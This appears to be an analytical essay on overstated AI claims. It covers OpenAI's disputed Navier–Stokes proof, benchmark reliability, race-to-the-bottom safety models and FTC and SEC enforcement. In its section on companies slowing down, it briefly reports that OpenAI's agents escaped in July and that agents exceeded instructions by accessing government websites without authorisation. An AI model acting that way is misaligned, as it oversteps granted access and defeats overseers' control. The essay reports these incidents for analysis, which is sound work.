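| 7 September 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Euler | smooth |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI | Euler | none |
| 8 September 2026 | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | smooth |
| 20 November 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Navier–Stokes | none |

OpenAI's September result proved statements C and D, which solves the problem as the Clay institute posed it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite. But statements A and B, which claim that fluids left alone stay smooth, could still have been true, because a fluid that breaks down when pushed might never do so on its own. Buckmaster and Alpöge's November proof is stronger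 because its blow-up needs no force. Zero force counts as a smooth force, so this proof both establishes a breakdown and disproves the matching smoothness claim. According to Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI*, an Israeli news report, many mathematicians had considered the unforced case the central question.

OpenAI also published its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. As The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, anyone can run the check, so nobody has to rely on the company's word. People still have to confirm that the theorem written in Lean is the intended one. For instance, if an error in the definitions let the force become infinite at the last moment, the proof would pass the check but prove something trivial. According to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, mathematicians recently found faults of this kind in some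 of OpenAI's other Lean proofs. Checking the theorem's statement is still far less work than checking the 166-page proof.

### Who deserves the credit

OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing a false rumour that rivals had solved two of the Clay problems. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem with a smooth force but hadn't finished Navier–Stokes. Sam Altman said OpenAI's staff were curious whether their model could do the same, and four days later it had. DeepSeek, by contrast, was following an existing product when it built its reasoning model.

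The two sides spoke by phone on 6 September, and their accounts conflict. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author and asked Buckmaster, "Why would you ruin your career?" In The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, Bubeck says he never tried to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work, but thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's proof. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career.

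Buckmaster also wanted to know whether OpenAI's model had learned from his drafts, which he had been putting into Codex. On 8 September OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before its release. It also said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The next day, according to Smithsonian magazine, it told the New York Times it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the previous two months to have influenced the system. That period includes August, when the pair made their breakthrough, but not the earlier part of a project that Buckmaster says had taken most of a year. The earlier drafts were probably less useful, since progress had been slow. The Next Web suggests that checking the agents' logs, which Codex plan the pair used, and whether its terms allowed training on their data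 would settle the matter.

How much humans helped depends partly on what counts as help. Bubeck had told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input", and Bubeck says nobody on his team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics. Buckmaster says the claim turned out to be untrue. According to OpenAI's own account, people made several important decisions. They gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, moved agents onto Navier–Stokes once the Euler problem was solved, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass the most useful insights from one group to another. The agents could also consult a stored copy of the internet, which probably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. All this involved a lot of management but not much help with the mathematics itself, so "very little human input" is accurate if it means mathematical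 ideas from OpenAI's staff but misleading if it means the whole project.

OpenAI conceded priority on the Euler problem with a force and said it would not claim the $1 million prize. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story were Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

### One proof and a success rate

A proof shows that a system solved a problem once, but a buyer wants to know how often it would solve the buyer's own problems. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Clay problem and a few others, then announced the one Clay problem they solved. This doesn't give a fair success rate, because OpenAI moved agents off the other problems partway through. In a study of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, researchers tried 67 problems and reported all the outcomes, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in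 Math Has Arrived* (2026). The system slightly improved on the best known result in 23, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Those results are far less famous than a blow-up, but they give a much better idea of what to expect from the system on the next problem.

A developer's budget also affects what a proof shows about its model. OpenAI said a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort, as Live Science reported in *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. In Michael Spence's terms, a proof is a good signal of quality because a developer with a weak model can't produce one. But a developer with a good model and 10,000 agents may produce a proof that an equally good model with 100 agents would miss. The announcement is therefore evidence of the model and the budget together. Customers normally get only the model, and in this case OpenAI used an internal model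 that they didn't get.

A theorem doesn't settle the question of AGI either, since most definitions also require abilities that a proof doesn't test. OpenAI was fairly restrained, calling the result further evidence of a new period of AI progress without saying that it amounted to AGI.

Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. CzechCrunch reported that he acknowledged the "cynical" interpretation of the timing and said it was wrong. A company hoping to raise money from the proof would have done better to publish it before selling the shares. The proof passed its computer checks, and his motives don't affect whether it is correct.

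### Famous problems as benchmarks

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' most prestigious prize, objected to the whole contest. Tao (2026) published their statement as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and over 7,000 people signed it within a week. Terence Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier, as Howlett recalls in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, so he is hard to dismiss as an enemy of AI.

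The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of progress because people could do it only by finding new ideas, which others then studied, simplified and taught. An AI system can now produce a solution without anyone understanding it, and a company that uses famous problems to show off its models has little reason to help people understand it. In their statement, the medallists complain that companies rush to announce results without properly explaining them or citing earlier work. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compares this to dropping someone on the summit of Everest from the air, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

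In *Align AI and Mathematics*, Pachter (2026), a computational biologist, agrees about the companies but adds that mathematicians haven't taken great care of students and ideas either. That may well be true, but it doesn't make the companies' conduct any better. The best reply comes from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs, and the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. A "village" of mathematicians may have to interpret what an AI produces, as they do with difficult human work.

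Nguyen is probably right that understanding can come after a proof. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read, but the two still built on it. Nguyen's reply is weaker on who will do the interpreting. The medallists say that AI-conceived ideas need willing mathematicians to develop them, but the profession gives most of its credit to whoever proves a theorem first, so there is little reward for explaining one that a machine has already proved. The work may also be enormous. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as computer code with no readable version, and the full explanation that he and Claude had produced ran to more than 250,000 pages, CzechCrunch reported.

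The simplest remedy would be for everyone to wait until a result is properly written up, but a developer or mathematician who waits alone risks losing the credit. Tao warned in September that even a rumour of progress could now set off a huge AI effort to finish the problem first, and that researchers might stop sharing promising ideas. Buckmaster had apologised that month for a paper he called "AI slop", saying outside pressure had forced him to release it early. Globes reported that in November he and Alpöge published their proof of a blow-up without a force before they had finished editing it, because they feared someone else would be first.

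## What overstated claims do to buyers and to the race

A company that overestimates what an AI system can do is likely to check the system's output too little, buy it for the wrong job or dismiss people the company still needs. Buyers have made all three mistakes. Proving that advertising caused them is harder, because people also get their expectations from the news, their colleagues and their own first attempts to use AI.

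### From the claim to the mistake

In *AI Enhances Our Performance, I Have No Doubt This One Will Do the Same*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2024) told volunteers that an AI would adapt the screen during a letter-recognition task and make them either better or worse at it. There was no AI, but volunteers had high expectations under both descriptions and did somewhat better when they thought an AI was there. A second experiment confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations.

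Buyers' expectations may therefore depend less on how one product is described than on the reputation of AI in general. If that holds outside the laboratory, a developer's boast also raises expectations of its rivals' products, and a careful seller's warnings about errors will do little to lower them.

The buyers who know least about AI may be the easiest to attract. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who understood AI less were more willing to use it, even though they thought it less capable, because it seemed magical to them. A disappointing benchmark score won't put off these buyers, and a phrase like "the AGI era" might well appeal to them.

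Using the product can add to buyers' false confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated how often language models' answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

Experience should correct these errors, but it can take a long time. In a 2025 trial, the nonprofit METR randomly decided whether 16 experienced developers could use AI on each of 246 real programming tasks. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Programming tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is no guide to how they perform now. Still, if experts misjudged AI's effect on their own work by nearly 40 percentage points, an office manager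 is unlikely to judge a chatbot more accurately.

Employers also cut staff because of what they expect AI to do later. Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed about 1,000 executives for *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI's Potential, Not Its Performance*. About 60% said their organisations had made cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% said they had made large cuts because of AI already in use.

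Some employers have reversed decisions to replace staff with AI. In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again. Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 jobs in 2025 after introducing a voice bot, then apologised and withdrew the cuts. Neither case shows that a developer's advertising was to blame, since companies cut jobs for many reasons. Reversals also get more attention than replacements that work. Klarna's announcement also advertised both Klarna and OpenAI.

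### Best performance and dependable performance

A buyer who plans to let a model work unsupervised needs to know how reliably it does easy jobs. The results tables published at a model's launch seldom include this. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures it with 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

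The questions come in families of four close variations, and the Google researchers put them to 18 models several times. Results for the top five models depended heavily on what counted as success:

| What counts as success | Top five models |
|---|---|
| A correct answer on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| At least one correct answer in four tries, across a family | 100% |
| A correct answer on all four tries, across a family | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

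If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get all 16 answers in a family (four questions, four tries each) right only about 61% of the time. The actual average is 86%, so the errors must cluster in certain families. This is useful to a buyer who can find out which kinds of task are affected. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less there than with text. A firm that uses AI to summarise contracts has less to fear from these failures than one that uses it to read meters from photographs.

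Small, cheap models did far worse. The least consistent one could solve nearly every family of questions given four tries at each question, but it got fewer than one family in five right every time. A customer who sees a demonstration of a developer's best model and then buys the cheap version could be badly misled, even though nothing in the demonstration was false.

The exam makes models look less reliable than they would be in ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues started each family of questions from one that at least one of five models from spring 2026 got wrong, and favoured failures that would look absurd.

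A small difference in reliability can change whether a purchase makes sense. Suppose a firm uses a model to process 10,000 documents a month and pays a checker $5,000 a month to catch errors that would otherwise cost $50 each. The checker is worth keeping if the model's error rate is above 1%. Without her, the firm would lose $15,000 a month at an error rate of 3%, but only $500 at 0.1%. A manager who reads that the model scored 99.9% on a hard benchmark, and assumes it will be as accurate on invoices, will get rid of the checker.

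### A model of the race

Overstated claims can also harm people who never buy the product, if the claims lead rival developers to hurry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over the following five years. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race that leads to the release of unsafe systems, tied for the highest severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths. They judged AI users and the public most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. These ratings are opinions about the future and don't separate the effect of overstated claims from the effect of real progress.

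*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known theory of how rivalry affects safety. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

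The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. When e, the level of enmity, is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

How careful the teams are depends on what they know. If they know nobody's capability, not even their own, a team that gives up a little safety ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s·e. The cost is extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The two sides balance when

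s·e/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(e·n − e + 1), again up to 1, so weak teams take more risks. If every team knows every other team's capability too, the strongest team wins, but the runner-up limits how safe it can be. If the capability gap between them is Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s. That isn't worth doing as long as s − Δ, the most it could get by winning, is no more than s(1 − e), what it gets if the leader succeeds. So the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake is s = Δ/e.

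With two teams, maximum enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, both teams choose total safety if they have no information, and the risk of disaster is zero. The risk rises to 1/3 if each team knows only its own capability, and to 5/12, or about 42%, if each also knows its rival's. For example, if the capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7, the winner chooses a safety of 0.9 when teams know only their own capability, but 0.1 when they know both. If the rival's capability were 0.5 instead, a leader that knew both would choose total safety.

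| µ | Enmity e | Risk: nobody knows anything | Risk: each knows its own capability | Risk: everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always at least as safe as private or public knowledge. Going from private to public knowledge can add risk, but it reduces risk when enmity is low and cutting corners makes a big difference to who wins, as the last row shows.

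The leading AI developers are closest to the case in which everyone knows everything, because their public models are weeks apart and independent testers publish the scores. Under this theory, that is dangerous, since a developer with a small and visible lead has little room for caution. The theory exaggerates the danger if there is no single finishing line, because a company that comes second this month can come first next month. It also treats safety only as a disadvantage, although customers value some kinds of safety, such as products that don't delete their files.

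### If the information is false

Armstrong and colleagues mention uncertain information as a possible refinement but don't model it. A rough extension shows what a false claim could do. Suppose team A has a capability of 1.5, team B has 0.7, and enmity is 1. The gap is 0.8, so A chooses a safety of 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If B then announces a capability of 1.3 and A believes it, A thinks the gap is only 0.2. It cuts its safety to 0.2 and still wins, but the risk rises to 80%, although neither team's capability has changed.

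B gains nothing by overstating its capability. With enmity at 0.5, its payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, because B gets some value from a rival's successful AI and none from a disaster. B would do better to hide its strength. If its capability were 1.3 and A believed it was 0.7, A would choose a safety of 0.8, and B could overtake A with a safety just under 0.6. So a developer that cared only about winning the race would understate its progress. Developers that overstate it do so to attract customers, investors and recruits, and the extra danger is a side effect that falls mostly on others.

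An overstated claim is fairly unlikely to make a sceptical rival cut its safety. Suppose rival A thinks B's claim has a probability q of being true. If A keeps its safety at 0.8, it wins only if the claim is false, so it expects a payoff of 0.8(1 − q). If it cuts its safety to 0.2, it wins either way and gets 0.2. A does better by staying cautious unless it thinks the claim is more than 75% likely to be true. An undefined claim of AGI probably wouldn't make a rival's engineers that confident, but a record score published next to it might.

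The effect of a claim also depends on how soon people think the race will end. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race over many rounds in which developers can follow safety precautions or skip them. In the model, when someone could reach the finish soon, developers who skipped precautions were bound to win, and society was worse off. When the finish was far away, private and public interests conflicted under different conditions, and society sometimes gained from more risk-taking. The paper also cites a principle from sociology that a belief can have real consequences whether or not it is true. So even a false announcement that AGI has arrived, or nearly has, could affect the race by making people think it will end soon.

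Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute that racing makes sense. They set out the usual argument as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other country does. They object that the argument leaves out the catastrophic risks of racing, which would fall on the winner too, and that a country can influence whether its rival races.

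Their objection makes beliefs about the rival much more important. Suppose the added risk takes 1.5 off each racing payoff, so that racing alone is worth 2.5 and racing together 0.5. If p is the probability that the rival races, then racing pays

0.5p + 2.5(1 − p)

and holding back pays 3(1 − p). Racing is better only if p is above one half. A country that thinks its rival is 40% likely to race should hold back, and one that thinks it is 60% likely should race. A boast that moves the estimate from one figure to the other would start a race that neither side wanted.

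### Code reds

In December 2022, about three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to create a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of new AI products and to "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An answer in its promotional material was wrong about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day.

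This is good evidence that a rival's success can lead a company to lower its standards, but poor evidence that exaggeration does so. Google was reacting to the millions of people using ChatGPT. OpenAI had released it as a free "research preview", and Sam Altman warned that month that it would be a mistake to rely on it for anything important.

OpenAI's code red in December 2025 was similar to Google's. Google had released Gemini 3 in November with strong scores, and Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other work, including advertising and shopping tools. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Executives said the model had been in preparation for months, which is plausible because training a new model takes longer than ten days. The code red moved people between projects and may have brought a release forward. Its link to safety is weaker than in Google's case.

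A clearer case of false information is the mistaken rumour about rivals' progress that prompted OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The result was a real proof, and as far as anyone knows no harm followed. But the episode shows that a leading developer may act on hearsay, without even a press release to support it.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking them in long-range nuclear missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence thought the Soviets might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by about 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

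The missile gap was in America's favour. By September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, and there were probably only four. This closely resembles the example in which B pretends to be stronger than it is. Khrushchev's bluff frightened a stronger rival into building faster, which left him further behind. Even after correcting the estimate, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though the false estimate wasn't the only reason for that number.

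The same thing could happen with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that its abilities are measured imprecisely, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. They also argue that the United States has adopted a story about racing China to superintelligence, although China doesn't yet appear intent on that race. If they are right, the United States is this time misjudging its rival's intentions more than its strength.

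Public models are easier to measure than Soviet missiles were. Anyone can test a Chinese open-weight model on the day it comes out, while American planners waited years for good photographs of the missiles. Governments can't easily test unreleased models, and false claims or rumours about those could do the most damage.

### Two companies that slowed down

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each said they had slowed down unilaterally, which suggests that parity does not always force developers to cut corners.

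OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The two main reasons given were the escape of OpenAI's agents in July and early evidence that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability. The new monitoring took up roughly 20% of the computing it monitored. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's announcement with Meta's speed.

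Sixteen days later, OpenAI launched Astra, and Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. The company was slowing its research while making stronger claims, so a bold announcement does not prove that a developer is racing harder.

OpenAI slowed down again in September. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar". The timing was convenient, since AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. But the delay also hurt OpenAI's position, because by the time GPT-6.2 Astra came out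 seven weeks later, Anthropic held first place on the Intelligence Index.

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November, to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model does what people intend. Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called the delay of at least six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That description is reasonable, given that a typical model stays in first place for seven weeks.

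Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If it kept doing this while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. These figures come from one group's forecasting model and have wide margins of error, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low. Even so, companies can overstate their caution as well as their abilities, and a reader who saw "six weeks" in a headline would probably have imagined a bigger effect.

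Outsiders also can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. The delay is therefore more likely to be real, since false statements in a prospectus are legally dangerous, but the November announcement is less of a new sacrifice. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies need "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, which could make its dates checkable, though thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet provided the full access it promised.

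The slowdowns may have been partly good business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom on safety, but says a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices made them choose it, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but it is unclear how much of the rise was due to the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway.

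The race model can accommodate this. Suppose a fraction a of what a team loses through precautions comes back to it in recruits and customers. Its score becomes c − (1 − a)s, and the leader can afford a safety of

s = Δ/(e(1 − a))

With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, recovering half the loss doubles the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6. But the leader in a race to the top also leads the ordinary race, and thezvi argues that Anthropic's strategy draws others into both. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field.

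### Ignored warnings and badly timed policy

People who have heard many exaggerated claims may stop listening to warnings. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If developers warn about 90% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones, a model that gets a warning has a 25% chance of being dangerous. If they start warning about 60% of harmless models, that chance falls to 14%.

Some of this discounting has already happened. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself and suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. Five months later Anthropic announced its delay. The delay was small enough that Giansiracusa could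 keep his doubts, but METR's study of Anthropic's research speed supported the warning. Sensible doubts about a speaker's motives can be a poor reason to doubt the message, especially when an outside tester has checked it.

False alarms can also lead governments to act too early or too late. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. A pause then would have used up political goodwill and taught researchers little. An exaggerated claim that AGI has arrived could cause the same waste by persuading a government to focus its effort on the wrong system. A government could also make the opposite error and dismiss the next claim because the last one was exaggerated. Governments can reduce both dangers by tying their rules to measured abilities, such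 as finding and exploiting software flaws, rather than to a developer's use of the word AGI.

Overstated claims can have some benefits too. A government or hospital that prepares for stronger AI a year early loses some money, but if it prepares a year late it may have no defence against automated attacks. Forecasters have often underestimated AI, so an exaggerated claim about today's model can still lead people to plan sensibly for next year's.

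Outsiders also correct many errors within days, as they did after the Astra launch and the claim about the ten Erdős problems. A subscriber who reads such a correction can cancel at the end of the month. The correction is much less useful to a ministry that has signed a contract for several years, a call centre that has dismissed its experienced staff, or a rival that has already ordered chips.

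## What restrains overstated claims

American advertising law penalises false statements of fact far more readily than vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, so a developer takes a greater legal risk by publishing a test score than by announcing a new era. *On Puffery* (2019), by Rebecca Tushnet of Harvard Law School, cites a federal appeals court that described two kinds of puffery: a boast so exaggerated that no reasonable buyer would rely on it, and a claim to be better than comparable products that is too vague to be more than an opinion. Courts can be generous to sellers. Tushnet's examples of possible puffery include a claim to have the cheapest prices in West Virginia, which someone could check.

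### Three sentences under the legal test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy. The FTC (1983) set out this test in its *Policy Statement on Deception* and still uses it. Private plaintiffs who sue for fraud must usually also show that they relied on the claim.

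The launch of GPT-6 Astra included the claims "Welcome to the AGI era" and "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3". An invented example for an accounting product is "This model will prepare your accounts without error."

The last two are statements of fact, because ARC Prize can confirm the score and one wrong ledger would disprove the promise about accounts. "Welcome to the AGI era" is much closer to puffery, especially since Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the same briefing. A plaintiff's best reply would be that OpenAI's own charter defines AGI, so customers could take the sentence to mean that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Calling it an opinion would not be a complete defence either, because the FTC can act against an opinion that the speaker doesn't honestly hold or that listeners reasonably take as a statement of fact. In 1978 it rejected a seller's argument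 that "electronic miracle" was mere puffery for a television antenna, because the seller's other exaggerated claims led buyers to take the phrase more seriously. By that reasoning, claiming AGI is riskier next to a table of record scores than on its own.

The FTC would have an arguable but difficult case that OpenAI's presentation of the ARC score was misleading. Astra did score 99.9% with the adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves. But the FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression, and a seller is liable if it has two reasonable readings and one is false. OpenAI put the score beside one that its previous model had earned under a different harness, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the improvement was much larger than it was. OpenAI disclosed the harness in a footnote, but the FTC warns that fine print may not correct a misleading headline. In OpenAI's favour,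 the FTC also considers the audience, and software developers read benchmark tables more carefully than the public does.

The accounting promise is misleading unless the model never makes a mistake, and no test can establish that. Suppose the seller tests it on 300 sets of accounts and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The test is useful because it makes an error rate above 1% unlikely, but it doesn't show that the model works "without error".

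The FTC presumes that any explicit claim is material, reasoning that a company wouldn't advertise something its customers didn't care about. Accuracy is plainly material to someone buying accounts. OpenAI could argue that few people choose an office assistant for its skill at puzzle games. Sam Altman's description of AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" would help OpenAI defend the first sentence, although welcoming people to an era suggests that the company thinks it matters to them.

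Reliance matters only in private suits. A firm that dismissed its bookkeeper after reading the accounting promise could show reliance fairly easily, but someone who subscribed to ChatGPT in the week of the launch would struggle to prove that Brockman's remark, rather than a demonstration or a friend, persuaded them.

### What the FTC and the states have done

The FTC began a coordinated campaign against false AI claims, Operation AI Comply, in September 2024. One early target was DoNotPay, which had claimed that its chatbot could replace a human lawyer. According to *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026), the agency started more than a dozen cases in 2025. Many of the latest involve claims made to businesses, so companies that buy AI have the same protection as households.

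The amounts of money have been small:

| Company | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Workado, 2025 | its detector could reliably spot AI-written text of all kinds | must have evidence for accuracy claims and report to the FTC for four years |
| Air AI, sued 2025, settled 2026 | its AI would bring customers growth and earnings, with refunds guaranteed | $18 million judgment, largely suspended; its operators pay $50,000 |
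| Cox Media Group and two partners, final August 2026 | its AI targeted advertisements using conversations that smart devices overheard | $930,000 in total |

The Air AI complaint also covered claims about replacing employees (DLA Piper, 2025), so it is the closest precedent for the invented accounting promise. CFO Dive reports that the FTC suspended most of the judgment because the company and its operators couldn't pay. The FTC alleged that Cox's service consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a markup. The FTC (2026) announced that the orders against Cox and its partners became final on 27 August. Each violation of an order can cost up to $53,088, so repeating a banned claim to 1,000 customers could cost about $53 million if each counted separately. The order is therefore a much stronger deterrent than the original payment. The FTC also resolved a case against Growth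 Cave in January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026).

None of these companies is a leading developer, and their products, unlike OpenAI's, were either fake or far worse than advertised. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy more relevant to the leading developers, covering companies that advertise accuracy but secretly steer their models' answers towards some other goal. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the proposal cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and similar language from OpenAI and xAI. If the FTC treats those adjectives as promises, it might be less willing to excuse other general claims as puffery.

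However, the proposal exempts ordinary mistakes, which are the usual way AI products disappoint their buyers. It is also not a rule, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) points out. Public comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC has given no date for a final version, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*, which adds that the agency has no test to tell deliberate steering from an honest error. The agency has also relaxed enforcement elsewhere, cancelling its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing company, in December 2025.

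State attorneys general have gone further. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight of them sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued in June. The eight mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they harmed users, especially children, but they also challenge its description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Texas made a similar complaint that month. OpenAI replied that it had worked with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce the risks, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*. These suits could show whether courts treat "reliable" as a factual claim about a chatbot or as sales talk. If they treat it as sales talk, they will almost certainly treat "the AGI era" the same way.

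### Investors and a stock-market listing

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. Its first cases over false AI claims came in March 2024, when two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. The SEC brought no such cases in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). One defendant, GenesisAI, allegedly invented a waiting list of customers for its marketplace of AI models. Its former chief executive agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and to give up another $50,000 with interest. The other two cases were against supposed trading platforms whose AI, the SEC says, produced no trades.

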